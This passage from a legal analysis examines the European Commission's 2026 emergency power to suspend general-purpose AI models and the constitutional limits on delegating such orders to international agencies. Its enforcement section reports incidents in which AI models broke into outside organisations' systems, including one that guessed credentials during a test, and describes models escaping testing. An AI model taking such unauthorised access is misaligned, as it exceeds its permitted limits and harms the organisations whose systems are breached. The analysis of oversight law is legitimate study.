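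| Access to the Commission's file | No specific right | No specific right | After the preliminary findings |
| Maximum duration | None | None | Does not apply |
| Penalty for disobedience | A fine | None specified | Does not apply |

A developer's right to reply to an Article 93 request or an interim order depends on Article 94. The developer could also rely on the Charter, which gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, but it would have to argue from general principles, whereas a company facing a fine can cite a specific paragraph.

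### Whether the Commission could create the power

The Commission adopted the 2026 regulation as an implementing act, a type of secondary law that fills in the details of legislation. A committee of national officials, which votes on each draft, approved the text. Member states therefore had some control over the emergency power, but the European Parliament and the ministers in the Council did not legislate for it. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act may carry out the parent law but not add to it.

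The European Commission cited two provisions of the AI Act as its authority. Article 92(6) concerns the arrangements for evaluating models, so it can hardly support an order to stop selling one. The only other provision it cited, Article 101(6), requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Act does not mention interim measures against the developer of a general-purpose model.

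A developer could argue that an order closing its business is neither an arrangement for proceedings nor a safeguard, particularly since the Commission can issue it only before any proceedings exist. The regulation's recitals do not explain the power and mention only that the Commission may "request measures" before opening a case, which is the wording of Article 93. The law firm CMS told clients in a summary that the draft implementing act "empowers" the Commission to order interim measures. If that is accurate, it nearly establishes the developer's argument, because an implementing act cannot confer a power that the legislature withheld.

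The Digital Omnibus strengthens this argument. The European Parliament and Council passed it on 8 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission adopted its regulation. For AI systems under the AI Office, they wrote the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose daily penalties into the Act itself, along with the right to see the file. They explained that the law had to settle certain "essential elements" of these powers and their safeguards. Implementing acts could cover only matters such as limitation periods and the practical details of disclosure. They did not amend the articles on enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. As a result, legislation gives a clear basis for daily penalties when a company disobeys an order about a chatbot it sells, but the emergency power over the model inside that chatbot rests on a few words about procedure.

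The developer can also draw some support from past judgments. In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled rules on patrolling sea borders that the Council had adopted only as a supplement to an existing law. The rules gave border guards coercive powers, and the court held that such serious interference with people's rights required a decision by the legislature. A company's freedom to do business carries less weight than personal liberty, so a court might treat a suspension differently. Still, an order removing a company's main product from 27 countries is severe by commercial standards.

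The Commission's best answer comes from competition law. The regulation in force in 1980 allowed the Commission to order companies to end an infringement but did not mention interim measures. Camera Care, a British camera dealer, asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission could order them anyway. The court held that it could, because a final decision might otherwise come too late to have any effect. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since the power to withdraw a dangerous model would be worth little if the Commission had to wait until the damage was done. The Commission could add that Article 5(3) restrains it, because the Act already lets it request a withdrawal without showing urgency or an infringement.

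This reply has weaknesses. Camera Care concerned a regulation under which the Commission could already give orders, whereas Article 93 refers to requests. The court also required interim measures to be temporary and to respect the company's procedural rights, and an order without an end date fits the first requirement poorly. After 1980, EU legislators began to write interim powers explicitly into their laws, as they did for competition in 2003 and for large platforms in 2022. The lack of an explicit interim power in the AI Act two years later therefore looks more like a choice than it would have in 1980.

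The text therefore seems to favor the developer's reading, though no court has ruled on the question. Winning might not help the company for long, because the Commission could replace an annulled order with an Article 93 request on the same day and rely on the urgency exception to shorten or postpone the hearing. The Commission would then have to enforce its request through later fines instead of issuing an order that binds at once. Separate limits would apply if legislators gave such a power to an EU agency instead of the Commission.

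The dispute raises the sovereignty complaint about advance consent on a smaller scale. A government that voted for the AI Act in 2024 could see from Article 93 that the Commission might ask a developer to withdraw a model, but not that it might order the model off the market indefinitely after a preliminary look at the evidence.

### Military use, training and older models

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters because governments often use the same models as everyone else. If Anthropic supplied a model like Claude Mythos 5 to European electricity companies to protect their networks, the exclusion would probably not cover that supply, even if an army also used the model. The Commission could then suspend a model that a country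 relies on for part of its defences, even if its government objected. The exclusion would cover a dedicated military version, which gives governments a reason to ask for one.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, as well as models that exist solely for scientific research. The Commission therefore cannot halt a training run. MIRI's draft treaty would do almost the opposite, pausing training but letting people keep running existing models. The Commission also cannot withdraw a model that a company uses only internally, because the power concerns commercial supply in the EU. Supply counts as commercial even when it is free of charge.

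Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, as PPC Land notes. Until then, the Commission would find it hard to establish the prima facie infringement that an interim order against them requires. The delay may not matter much because companies replace their leading models every few months, but some older models remain in other companies' products for years.

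Some of a developer's duties begin before release. According to the European Commission, a company must notify it as soon as the company knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The company is then in the awkward position of already having duties while its testing work is outside the Act, as was the case in the incidents of summer 2026.

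### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with technical discussions rather than orders. The European Commission calls these discussions "a first tool of choice" and told developers that they would continue after 2 August. Its summary of the new powers includes evaluations, risk reduction, fines and requests to withdraw a model, but not interim measures. Staffing may be one reason for the caution. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before enforcement began. A unit of that size would struggle to run the tests for an emergency order, defend the order at a hearing and monitor every other developer at the same time.

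The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent information requests to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks were also asked about their additional duties. He contrasts the requests with the very cooperative approach of the previous year. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could supply the early evidence that an emergency order requires.

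The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic, in which a recent model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about that report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that the questions concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

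The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although headlines called this an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. A developer can argue that the models were still in testing, so the exclusion for development work protects everything that happened. The Commission can reply that the exclusion was meant for work inside a laboratory, and that a company with models already on sale must manage its risks and security properly. Virkkunen's list of topics fits the Commission's argument better, because it concerns how the companies run their operations more than what one unreleased model did.

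A third company, Google, disclosed a similar incident in September. One of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) discusses this incident alongside the EU's claim that its existing rules give regulators the tools they need. If the exclusion for testing covers all such cases, the Commission will have no power over some of the most serious AI incidents so far until the models involved go on sale.

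An interim order would have done little during the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had any enforcement powers, and taking a product off the market would not have stopped agents in a test environment. The power would be more useful when a developer plans to release a model that has already escaped once. The Commission could then try to keep the model off the market until the developer had shown what went wrong. The Commission would still need a prima facie finding of infringement, and the developer would argue that it could not have broken the rules on models for sale before selling anything.

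By December the inquiries had moved towards formal cases. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office might open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). None of these reports mentions an order or request to take a model off the market.

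Formal proceedings would expose OpenAI and Anthropic to fines, but they would also improve the companies' legal position. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the companies preliminary findings and give them 21 days to respond and access to the file. On a literal reading of Article 5(3), the Commission also could not issue an interim order over the same conduct once proceedings opened. If it believed that either company's next release was an urgent danger, it would have to issue the order before opening proceedings or rely on an Article 93 request.

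## Whether a constitution allows the power to be handed over

The dispute over the Commission's emergency order is about powers that member states had already handed over to the EU. A global agency could issue similar orders only if each of its members handed over the power to do so, which the member's constitution might not allow. The law on such transfers, which courts developed in cases about scrap metal, government bonds and a pesticide, would permit some of the proposed AI agencies and rule out others.

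### Consent given in advance

The classic statement that a treaty does not diminish sovereignty comes from the *Wimbledon* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1923. In 1921 Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that a sovereign state must be free to stay neutral in a war between its neighbours. The court rejected the argument. It reasoned that every treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

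The same reasoning applies to AI. A government that wants its rivals to stop dangerous training runs must be able to promise that its own companies will stop too. If its constitution prevented it from making a binding promise, it would have less influence over the danger, even though it would formally have more freedom.

But Germany's 1919 promise specified that it was opening the Kiel Canal and to whom, and the obligation had not changed when the *Wimbledon* arrived. By contrast, a treaty that lets an agency suspend AI models creates duties that are unknown until the agency writes them. A parliament that ratified the MIRI draft in 2027 would be accepting pauses for "worrisome" behaviour without knowing what evaluators would find worrisome in 2030. Critics therefore say that the parliament would be consenting to a procedure for making orders, and that this is weaker than consenting to the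 orders themselves.

A parliament can take back power from a national regulator much more easily than from an international agency, which limits the usual comparison between the two. It can amend the national statute by an ordinary majority, question the responsible minister or cut the regulator's budget. To change an international agency's mandate, it must persuade the other members or leave the treaty. Advance consent is therefore a weaker justification when the treaty is old, the technology has changed and leaving has serious drawbacks.

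Some treaties deal with this by letting members opt out of later changes. Amendments to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind each member unless it rejects them within a fixed period, and the United States rejected one set in July 2025. An AI treaty could use this method for changes to its training limits, which can usually wait a few months. It would not work for a 30-day suspension, because the order would expire before most governments had decided whether to object. Letting a state opt out immediately would in effect give it a veto. The quality of a state's consent to emergency orders therefore depends mostly on how tightly the original treaty defines the power.

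### The Meroni limit

EU law has had a test for this since 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Commission's forerunner, had left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run a scheme that kept down the price of scrap metal, including working out what each steel company owed. When the Italian steelmaker Meroni did not pay, the High Authority ordered the company to pay without properly explaining the sum, and argued that it did not have to give full reasons because it had delegated the work.

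The Court of Justice annulled the order. If the High Authority had done the work itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish its data, and it could not escape those duties by delegating. More generally, the court held that an EU institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that judges can review strictly against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the delegate would then make policy in place of the institution that the treaties made responsible for it.

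The case file shows that the two parts of the judgment had different origins. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, found that the advocate general, who advises the judges, was mainly concerned with judicial protection and would have accepted the delegation if companies had kept their full right to challenge decisions. The judges added the argument about the balance of powers between institutions on their own initiative. A company under an AI suspension order could use both arguments, since it would want reasons that a court could check and a decision-maker authorised to make policy.

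Meroni does not restrict the power the Commission now holds over AI models. The treaties established the Commission, and the AI Office is part of it, as *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) explains. The limit would matter if the EU moved the power to a separate agency. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares enforcement by the Commission, by a separate agency and by a mixture of the two, and prefers the mixture. A separate agency might face less political pressure when deciding whether to stop a model, but Meroni would limit its discretion.

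### The short-selling case

The Court of Justice case closest to the question of AI suspensions concerns financial markets. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. After the 2008 crisis, the EU gave one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an emergency power to restrict or ban short selling in national markets. ESMA's measures override those of national regulators. The United Kingdom, then a member state with a very large financial industry, had opposed the power during the legislative process and lost. In May 2012 it asked the court to annul the power.

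The court upheld the power in January 2014 because the legislation closely restricted it. The restrictions appear in the court's press release, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014). The table shows what each restriction might look like for AI.

| Limit on ESMA | Possible equivalent for an AI agency | Could an AI agency copy it? |
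|---|---|---|
| A threat to financial markets or stability, with cross-border implications | A listed danger that reaches several states | Partly, because AI dangers are harder to measure |
| National regulators have not acted, or have acted inadequately | The developer's home state gets a short deadline to act first | Yes, at the cost of some delay |
| ESMA must consider how far the measure addresses the threat or helps regulators monitor it | The agency considers whether a stop would reduce the danger | Yes, but it would often rule out action on published models |
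| No risk of regulatory arbitrage, and no disproportionate harm to markets | The agency weighs users' moves to other models and the loss of defensive uses | Partly, because the effects are hard to predict |
| Consultation with the European Systemic Risk Board | Consultation with a scientific panel | Yes |
| Notice to the national regulators concerned | Notice to the governments concerned | Yes |
| Review at least every three months | Review before any renewal | Yes |
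| The Commission can define the criteria further | Member states define the criteria further | Yes, if they keep them up to date |

The trigger for emergency powers would be the hardest part to copy from financial regulation. A financial regulator can point to public prices and trading volumes, whereas an AI agency would rely on test results that the developer may dispute. Legislators could narrow the agency's discretion by requiring a second team to reproduce the result on the version on sale. In the 30-day example, this rule would settle the argument about the wrong version, probably within days. It would also give a court something definite to check. However, a closed list of dangers would not cover new kinds of danger.

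The condition about national inaction protects sovereignty the most, because it gives the member state the first chance to deal with its own company. Its deadline for acting could be as short as 24 hours. The EU's rules on general-purpose models contain no similar condition.

The effectiveness condition would be hard to meet for models that developers have released for anyone to download. Users who already have a copy can keep running it, so an order against the developer might do little to reduce the danger. An agency bound by ESMA's rules would have to consider this before acting, and sometimes it should conclude that a suspension would be pointless.

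The Commission's own emergency power over AI looks loosely constrained compared with these limits. Article 5(3) of its 2026 regulation does not require notice to national authorities, regular reviews or an end date. If legislators handed that power unchanged to an agency, the Court of Justice would have good grounds to strike it down. EU law allows the Commission more discretion because the member states gave it executive functions in the treaties and the European Parliament can dismiss it.

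ESMA has used its power cautiously. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, it required investors to report short positions of 0.1% or more of a company's share capital, half the usual threshold. It renewed the measure three times and let it lapse a year later. National regulators, including those of France, Italy and Spain, imposed the bans on short selling in spring 2020. The three-monthly review seems to have worked as legislators intended, though a reporting duty is a far lighter burden on investors than a suspension would be on an AI company.

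### Outvoted states

Niilo Jääskinen, the advocate general in the ESMA case, accepted that the legislation left the agency little discretion but still recommended annulling the power. He objected that the EU had used the wrong treaty article, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation* (2013). The EU had relied on Article 114, which allows laws that harmonise national rules for the internal market and lets a qualified majority of governments outvote the rest. In his view, an agency that overrides a national regulator replaces the national decision with its own, which does not harmonise anything. He suggested Article 352 instead, which requires every government to agree and the Commission to alert national parliaments.

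The court disagreed. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014), harmonisation can include measures about a specific product and, if necessary, "individual measures concerning those products". This helps the AI Act, which also rests on the internal market. An order to withdraw one company's model is an individual measure about a product, so it does not need a unanimous vote.

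*The European Court of Justice selling us short* criticises the judgment for being brief and not fully engaging with Jääskinen's arguments. The criticism is justified, because he had identified where a state's consent becomes weak. The United Kingdom had agreed in a treaty to majority voting, the majority then created ESMA's power, and ESMA could use that power against the British regulator's wishes. Each step was lawful, but the British Parliament had approved only the first. A global AI treaty that let a majority of members create new emergency powers later would put the minority in the same position.

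### An agency that proposes and a political body that decides

Suspending a major AI model may require more judgement than Meroni allows an agency to exercise, because it means weighing the danger of leaving the model running against the harm suspension would do to the hospitals, banks and security teams that use it. EU banking law handles a similar problem by dividing the decision. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for rescuing or breaking up a large failing bank, but the plan takes effect only if the Commission endorses it.

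The Commission has 24 hours from receiving the plan to endorse it or object to its discretionary parts. Within the first 12 hours, it can propose that the Council, where national ministers sit, object on certain grounds, such as that a rescue is not in the public interest. If an objection requires changes, the board has eight hours to revise the plan. In a June 2024 judgment on the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this arrangement complied with Meroni. It also held that the Commission must defend the plan in court, because the Commission's endorsement makes it binding.

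A right of refusal alone would not have been enough. The High Authority had kept one over the scrap-metal bodies in 1958, and the court found it insufficient. The Commission and the Council can also substitute their own assessment for the board's.

The court refined the rule in December 2025, in a case brought by the Latvian bank ABLV. The board had decided, without the Commission's endorsement, that a rescue was not in the public interest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the board could make this decision alone because it only had to determine whether a rescue met the legal conditions. Its refusal ended the procedure without imposing concrete measures or committing any money.

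On this model, an AI agency could decide by itself that the evidence did not justify a suspension, but it would need political endorsement to order one. A day's delay would be acceptable in most emergencies, and the company would know whom to sue. But ministers or commissioners would have a few hours to assess technical evidence that their own staff had not produced, and many would simply sign. A global agency would also need a political body to endorse its orders. In the MIRI draft, the obvious candidate is the Executive Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

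If the EU itself wanted to join such an agency, a member state or an EU institution could ask the Court of Justice to rule on the treaty beforehand. In 2019 the Court approved the investment tribunals in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, partly because they could not annul EU measures or question the level of public protection the EU had chosen. An agency that could order a model off the European market after the Commission had judged it safe would be harder to approve.

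### Germany's limits on transferring power

Since 1949, Article 24 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has allowed the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute. Article 23, added in 1992, governs transfers to the EU. These transfers need the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. If they change the substance of the constitution, they need a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Article 79(3) protects a few principles, including human dignity and democracy, from any amendment.

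A court can void a country's approval of a treaty if too few legislators voted for it. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided the country's approval of a new European patent court because the Bundestag, the lower house, had passed it with only about 35 members present, short of the required two-thirds majority. The Bundestag had to vote again. An AI treaty closely connected to the EU might need the same majority, and if a government treated it as a routine agreement, a court could void the approval years later.

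The most important limits come from the same court's 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the EU. The judges allowed Germany to ratify the treaty, but held that the Basic Law lets it transfer only specific powers. Germany may not let an outside body decide the extent of that body's own powers. The Bundestag must also keep a meaningful role in areas such as criminal law, the use of force, and taxes and public spending. The court found that the statute accompanying the treaty gave the German parliament too little say over later extensions of EU power, and parliament replaced it within months. Under the new statute, Germany's minister may vote for a measure based on Article 352 only after parliament has passed a law. Jääskinen's route for ESMA would therefore have required a vote in the German parliament.

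A suspension power over commercial AI models does not obviously fall within any of the protected areas. The MIRI draft has a different problem under the Lisbon judgment. Its Executive Council could rewrite the agreement without Germany's consent, which comes very close to letting an outside body determine its own powers. Germany could probably ratify only if each amendment went back to its parliament.

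Smaller changes would be easier. In 2001 the court held that the government did not need new parliamentary approval for NATO's 1999 strategy. The strategy added crisis missions that the founders had not planned, but the court found that it developed the existing treaty without altering it. By analogy, an AI agency could probably lower a computing limit within a range the treaty had set, but it would need fresh consent to extend a treaty on training to models already on sale.

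### The bond-buying conflict

In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court showed that it would enforce these limits. The European Central Bank (ECB) had begun buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015 under its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). A group of Germans complained that the ECB had moved from monetary policy, which the member states had transferred to the EU, into economic policy, which they had kept. The German court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018.

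The German court rejected that answer. It held that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the programme's economic effects, for example on savers and house prices, against its monetary aim. It called the Court of Justice's reasoning on this point incomprehensible and declared that both the ECB's decisions and the EU judgment exceeded the powers Germany had transferred. Because it could not give orders to the ECB, it ordered Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop taking part in the programme after three months unless the ECB explained itself.

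To resolve the conflict, the ECB provided documents on how it had weighed the effects of its bond purchases. The Bundestag voted in July 2020 that the documents were sufficient, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In April 2021 the constitutional court rejected a request for further enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June and closed them in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent another such ruling. The government could not promise how the court's independent judges would rule, and the court has not withdrawn its claim to the final word.

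A German AI company would find it hard to use this precedent against the Commission's emergency power. The court acts only when an EU body has obviously exceeded its powers in a way that significantly shifts authority away from the member states. The Commission may have lacked a proper basis for its 2026 regulation, but the AI Act already let it request the withdrawal of a model. The regulation changed how the Commission could act more than it changed the division of power between the EU and Germany. A company would have a stronger case if an agency set up to prevent catastrophes began suspending models for their answers about politics.

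A constitutional challenge is also slow for a company facing a 30-day suspension. The bond case took about five years, and even the final grace period was three times as long as such a suspension. An agency can prepare for a challenge by recording, when it issues an order, how it weighed the harm to customers against the danger. The ECB ended its dispute by providing a similar explanation. The Federal Constitutional Court also reviews whether EU acts respect fundamental rights, under a separate line of cases known as Solange.

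### The United States and the pesticide case

The US Constitution has no clause on transferring power to international bodies. It gives legislative power to Congress, requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and specifies how federal officers are appointed. Opponents of international delegation argue that a foreign official who issues binding orders inside the country bypasses all these rules.

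The leading case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty the US Senate approved in 1988, developed countries had to stop producing it by 2005 except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, including 7,659 tonnes of new production. They also said each country should take its existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts, although the country's stockpile seemed at least as large as its whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for ignoring the parties' conditions.

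In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulators, ruled against the Council. It held that decisions made by the parties to a treaty were not "law" that American courts could enforce. If they were, the judges wrote, Congress would have delegated lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's approval. They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the countries' representatives later agreed on a maximum speed of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American speed limits had changed. Without action by Congress, such agreements are enforceable "not through the federal courts, but through international negotiations".

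An AI company would quote this passage as soon as a suspension began, because the agency's order, like the speed limit, would be a later decision of a treaty body. The Supreme Court took a similar view of judgments of the International Court of Justice in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

The ruling is narrower than its reputation, because the court did not declare any delegation unconstitutional. It interpreted the treaty and the statute in a way that avoided the question. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the parties had merely agreed to agree later. He left open whether the United States would be bound by the rulings of an international tribunal whose authority it had accepted. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), a blog post published two days after the ruling by a scholar whose work the judges had cited,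 nonetheless emphasised the rejection of international delegation. Within a week, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that everyone seemed "pretty taken" with the constitutional suggestion.

The statute in the case also shows that Congress has sometimes accepted future international decisions in advance. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adopt "adjustments" without new ratification, and the Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include them. For methyl bromide, however, Congress tied the EPA to the timetable in effect on 21 October 1998. In an AI statute, Congress could likewise freeze the treaty's limits at a given date, which would avoid most constitutional doubts, but the limits would soon be out of date. Accepting later changes automatically would keep the law current but give companies a stronger constitutional case against it.

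### Appointments, delegation and a possible answer

The first of American critics' two main constitutional objections rests on the Appointments Clause. It requires anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law to be appointed by the President with the Senate's consent or, for lesser officers, by the President alone, a court or the head of a department. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General. If the Director-General's rules directly bound a company in Texas, critics would say that the Director-General was doing a federal officer's job without a valid appointment. Defenders can reply that the Director-General holds an international office under a treaty, but this reply becomes less convincing the more the Director-General's orders resemble those of an American regulator.

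The non-delegation doctrine requires Congress to give anyone who exercises delegated power an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this requirement leniently for decades, and in 2025 it upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission. But the Commission is part of the American government, where Congress can supervise it, and an American court could not assume that Congress would be able to supervise a supranational regulator.

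Julian Ku, a law professor, argued in 2000 that delegations to international organisations can move federal power outside the constitutional structure meant to keep it accountable. Curtis Bradley raised related concerns in 2003 and proposed that courts should presume the decisions of international bodies have no domestic force until Congress or another authorised American institution gives it to them. The pesticide ruling came close to this approach. Edward Swaine replied in 2004 that the constitutional objections were overstated, and suggested that such delegations can even serve one of the purposes of federalism by spreading power among several institutions instead of concentrating it in Washington.

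Swaine's argument is stronger for a standing body that sets technical rules than for an agency that can close a business overnight, because dividing power protects a company only if one of the institutions can stop a mistake. Another reply to the critics is that Congress can pass a statute that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. This power preserves sovereignty in the long run, but Congress seldom passes a law within 30 days.

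The safest design under current American law would therefore place a US official between the agency and the company. Congress could, for example, authorise the Secretary of Commerce to adopt an international suspension order if the evidence met a standard written into the statute. A properly appointed officer would then make the binding decision under a principle set by Congress. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that this need not be slow. But the secretary would need real freedom to refuse, or critics could call the approval a formality. Each refusal would put the United States in breach of the treaty and might encourage other members to refuse.

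In 1988 Congress let panels of American and Canadian experts replace US courts in reviewing certain import duties. It also added a fallback: if courts struck down the panels' binding force, the President could accept the panels' decisions instead. Timber companies challenged the system in 2005, but a trade settlement ended the case before any court ruled on the constitutional question. An AI statute could include a similar fallback, so that the country could still carry out the regulator's orders after a successful lawsuit.

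### China and the United Kingdom

China's constitution does not provide for transferring sovereign powers to an international organisation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties, and the 2023 Law on Foreign Relations requires that treaties be consistent with the constitution and that carrying them out not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. China does accept some intrusive arrangements, including international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. A Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce a foreign agency's suspension order against the government's wishes. China would probably insist on carrying out any order through its own ministries, and on a veto like the one in the MIRI draft.

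The United Kingdom has almost no constitutional barrier to such a transfer, because Parliament can pass any law. Treaties have no force in British courts until a statute gives them effect. The European Communities Act 1972 gave EU law effect "without further enactment", including rules and decisions that EU institutions had not yet made. In the *Factortame* litigation of 1990 and 1991, British judges set aside a later Act of Parliament because it conflicted with EU law.

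The UK Parliament could give a global AI agency authority over British developers in one short statute and just as freely repeal it a year later, as it took back powers from the EU after the 2016 referendum on membership. The United Kingdom might then be in breach of the treaty, but the agency's orders would have no force in British courts.

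## How an international order comes to bind a company

A state that lawfully ratifies a treaty accepts the agency's power, but the developer in the 30-day example may still ask why it has to obey, since it signed nothing and treaties usually create duties only between governments. The treaty's drafters can make the order bind the company itself, or bind a national regulator that must then act against the company. If they do neither, the order binds only the state, whose government has to find the power to enforce it in its own law.

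### When the order names the company

The EU uses the most direct method. Under its treaties, a Commission decision binds the person it is addressed to and takes effect when the Commission notifies that person. No ministry, parliament or court in the company's home country has to act first. If the agency in the example had this power and sent its order on a Monday morning, the developer would be breaking the law by still answering users' requests that afternoon.

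Direct effect can let other people rely on the same rule. The doctrine dates from a 1963 case in which the Dutch company Van Gend en Loos challenged the customs duty on a chemical it had imported from Germany. Dutch customs had charged 8% instead of 3%, although the treaty that founded the European Economic Community forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods. The Dutch government argued that importers could not enforce this ban in court. The Court of Justice held that they could, because the rule was clear and unconditional and needed no national legislation. An order to stop serving a named model for 30 days would meet that test, but an instruction to "take appropriate measures" would not, because somebody would first have to choose the measures.

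The order must also be addressed to the company it is meant to bind. In 2007 the Court of Justice considered a dispute between two Italian firms over a contract for doors. One firm relied on a Commission decision about safety certificates. The court held that the firm could not use the decision against another private company, because the Commission had addressed it to the member states. By the same reasoning, if the agency addressed its order to Germany, a German developer could argue that the order imposed duties on Germany alone.

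Even when an order names a company, national law determines whether it binds that company. The Dutch constitution gives force to treaties and decisions of international institutions if their content can bind everyone and the government has published them. They then prevail over conflicting Dutch statutes. The treaty might therefore bind a Dutch developer without a Dutch statute, although a court would have to decide whether the constitutional rule covers an order against one named company. The same order would not bind a British developer until Parliament had passed an Act giving it effect.

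This route is weak at enforcement because the Commission has no police or bailiffs. When a company refuses to pay a fine, national authorities collect it under their ordinary rules of civil procedure, after checking only that the Commission's decision is authentic. The EU treaties provide this shortcut only for payments, not for orders to stop doing something. The Commission could fine a defiant developer repeatedly, but it would need national officials to enter a data centre and switch off the machines. Hardware keys shared between states could switch off the machines without officials.

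A company with no staff or assets in the member states is harder still to compel. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce the penalties of foreign governments, so a developer with its staff, servers and bank accounts in the United States could ignore a fine if it was willing to lose its European business. Most large developers would obey rather than accept that loss, but only in Europe. *International AI Institutions* describes a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to other markets. A suspension seems less likely to spread this way, because a company that has just lost a month's sales in Europe has a strong reason to keep selling elsewhere.

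### When the order goes to a national regulator

EU data protection law puts a national regulator between the supranational body and the company. A business that operates across Europe answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office, which for Meta is Ireland. The national regulators sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which can give orders to a regulator but not to a company.

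Under the emergency procedure in Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any national regulator concerned can skip the usual consultation and act at once in exceptional circumstances, even if another country's regulator is responsible for the company. Its measures apply only on its own territory and last for three months at most, and it must explain them to the other regulators concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission. If it believes a final measure is urgently needed, it can ask the board for a binding decision, which the board must make by simple majority within two weeks of the file being complete. A regulator can also go straight to the board when the responsible regulator has failed to act in an urgent case.

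Norway used this procedure against Meta in 2023. Its regulator objected to behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements according to what people do online. Meta's legal grounds for the practice were that its contract with users required it and that the company had a legitimate interest in it. In July the regulator banned Meta from relying on either ground for users in Norway for three months from 4 August, and it later began charging a penalty of one million kroner (about $100,000) a day. A court in Oslo refused Meta's request to suspend the ban. Because the ban was due to lapse in early November and Meta was still using the same practice in the rest of Europe, the regulator requested a final measure for the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

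The board agreed on 27 October. Its order gave the Irish regulator two weeks to impose a ban, which would take effect one week after the regulator notified Meta, according to EFDPO's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023). Ireland adopted the ban on 10 November, the last day allowed (EDPB, 2023).

The Irish regulator had opposed the decision it was carrying out. Brussels Signal's *EU watchdog demands ban on Facebook and Instagram behavioural advertising* (2023) reported that the regulator considered a ban counterproductive because Meta was already giving up the disputed practice. The regulator could choose the wording of the ban and had to defend it, but it could not refuse to impose one. Norway's regulator sits on the board without a vote because Norway is outside the EU. A national regulator's signature on an order therefore does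 not prove that the country agrees with it. This matters for sovereignty because a government could present an AI agency's order to its public as a national decision even though its own regulator had argued against it.

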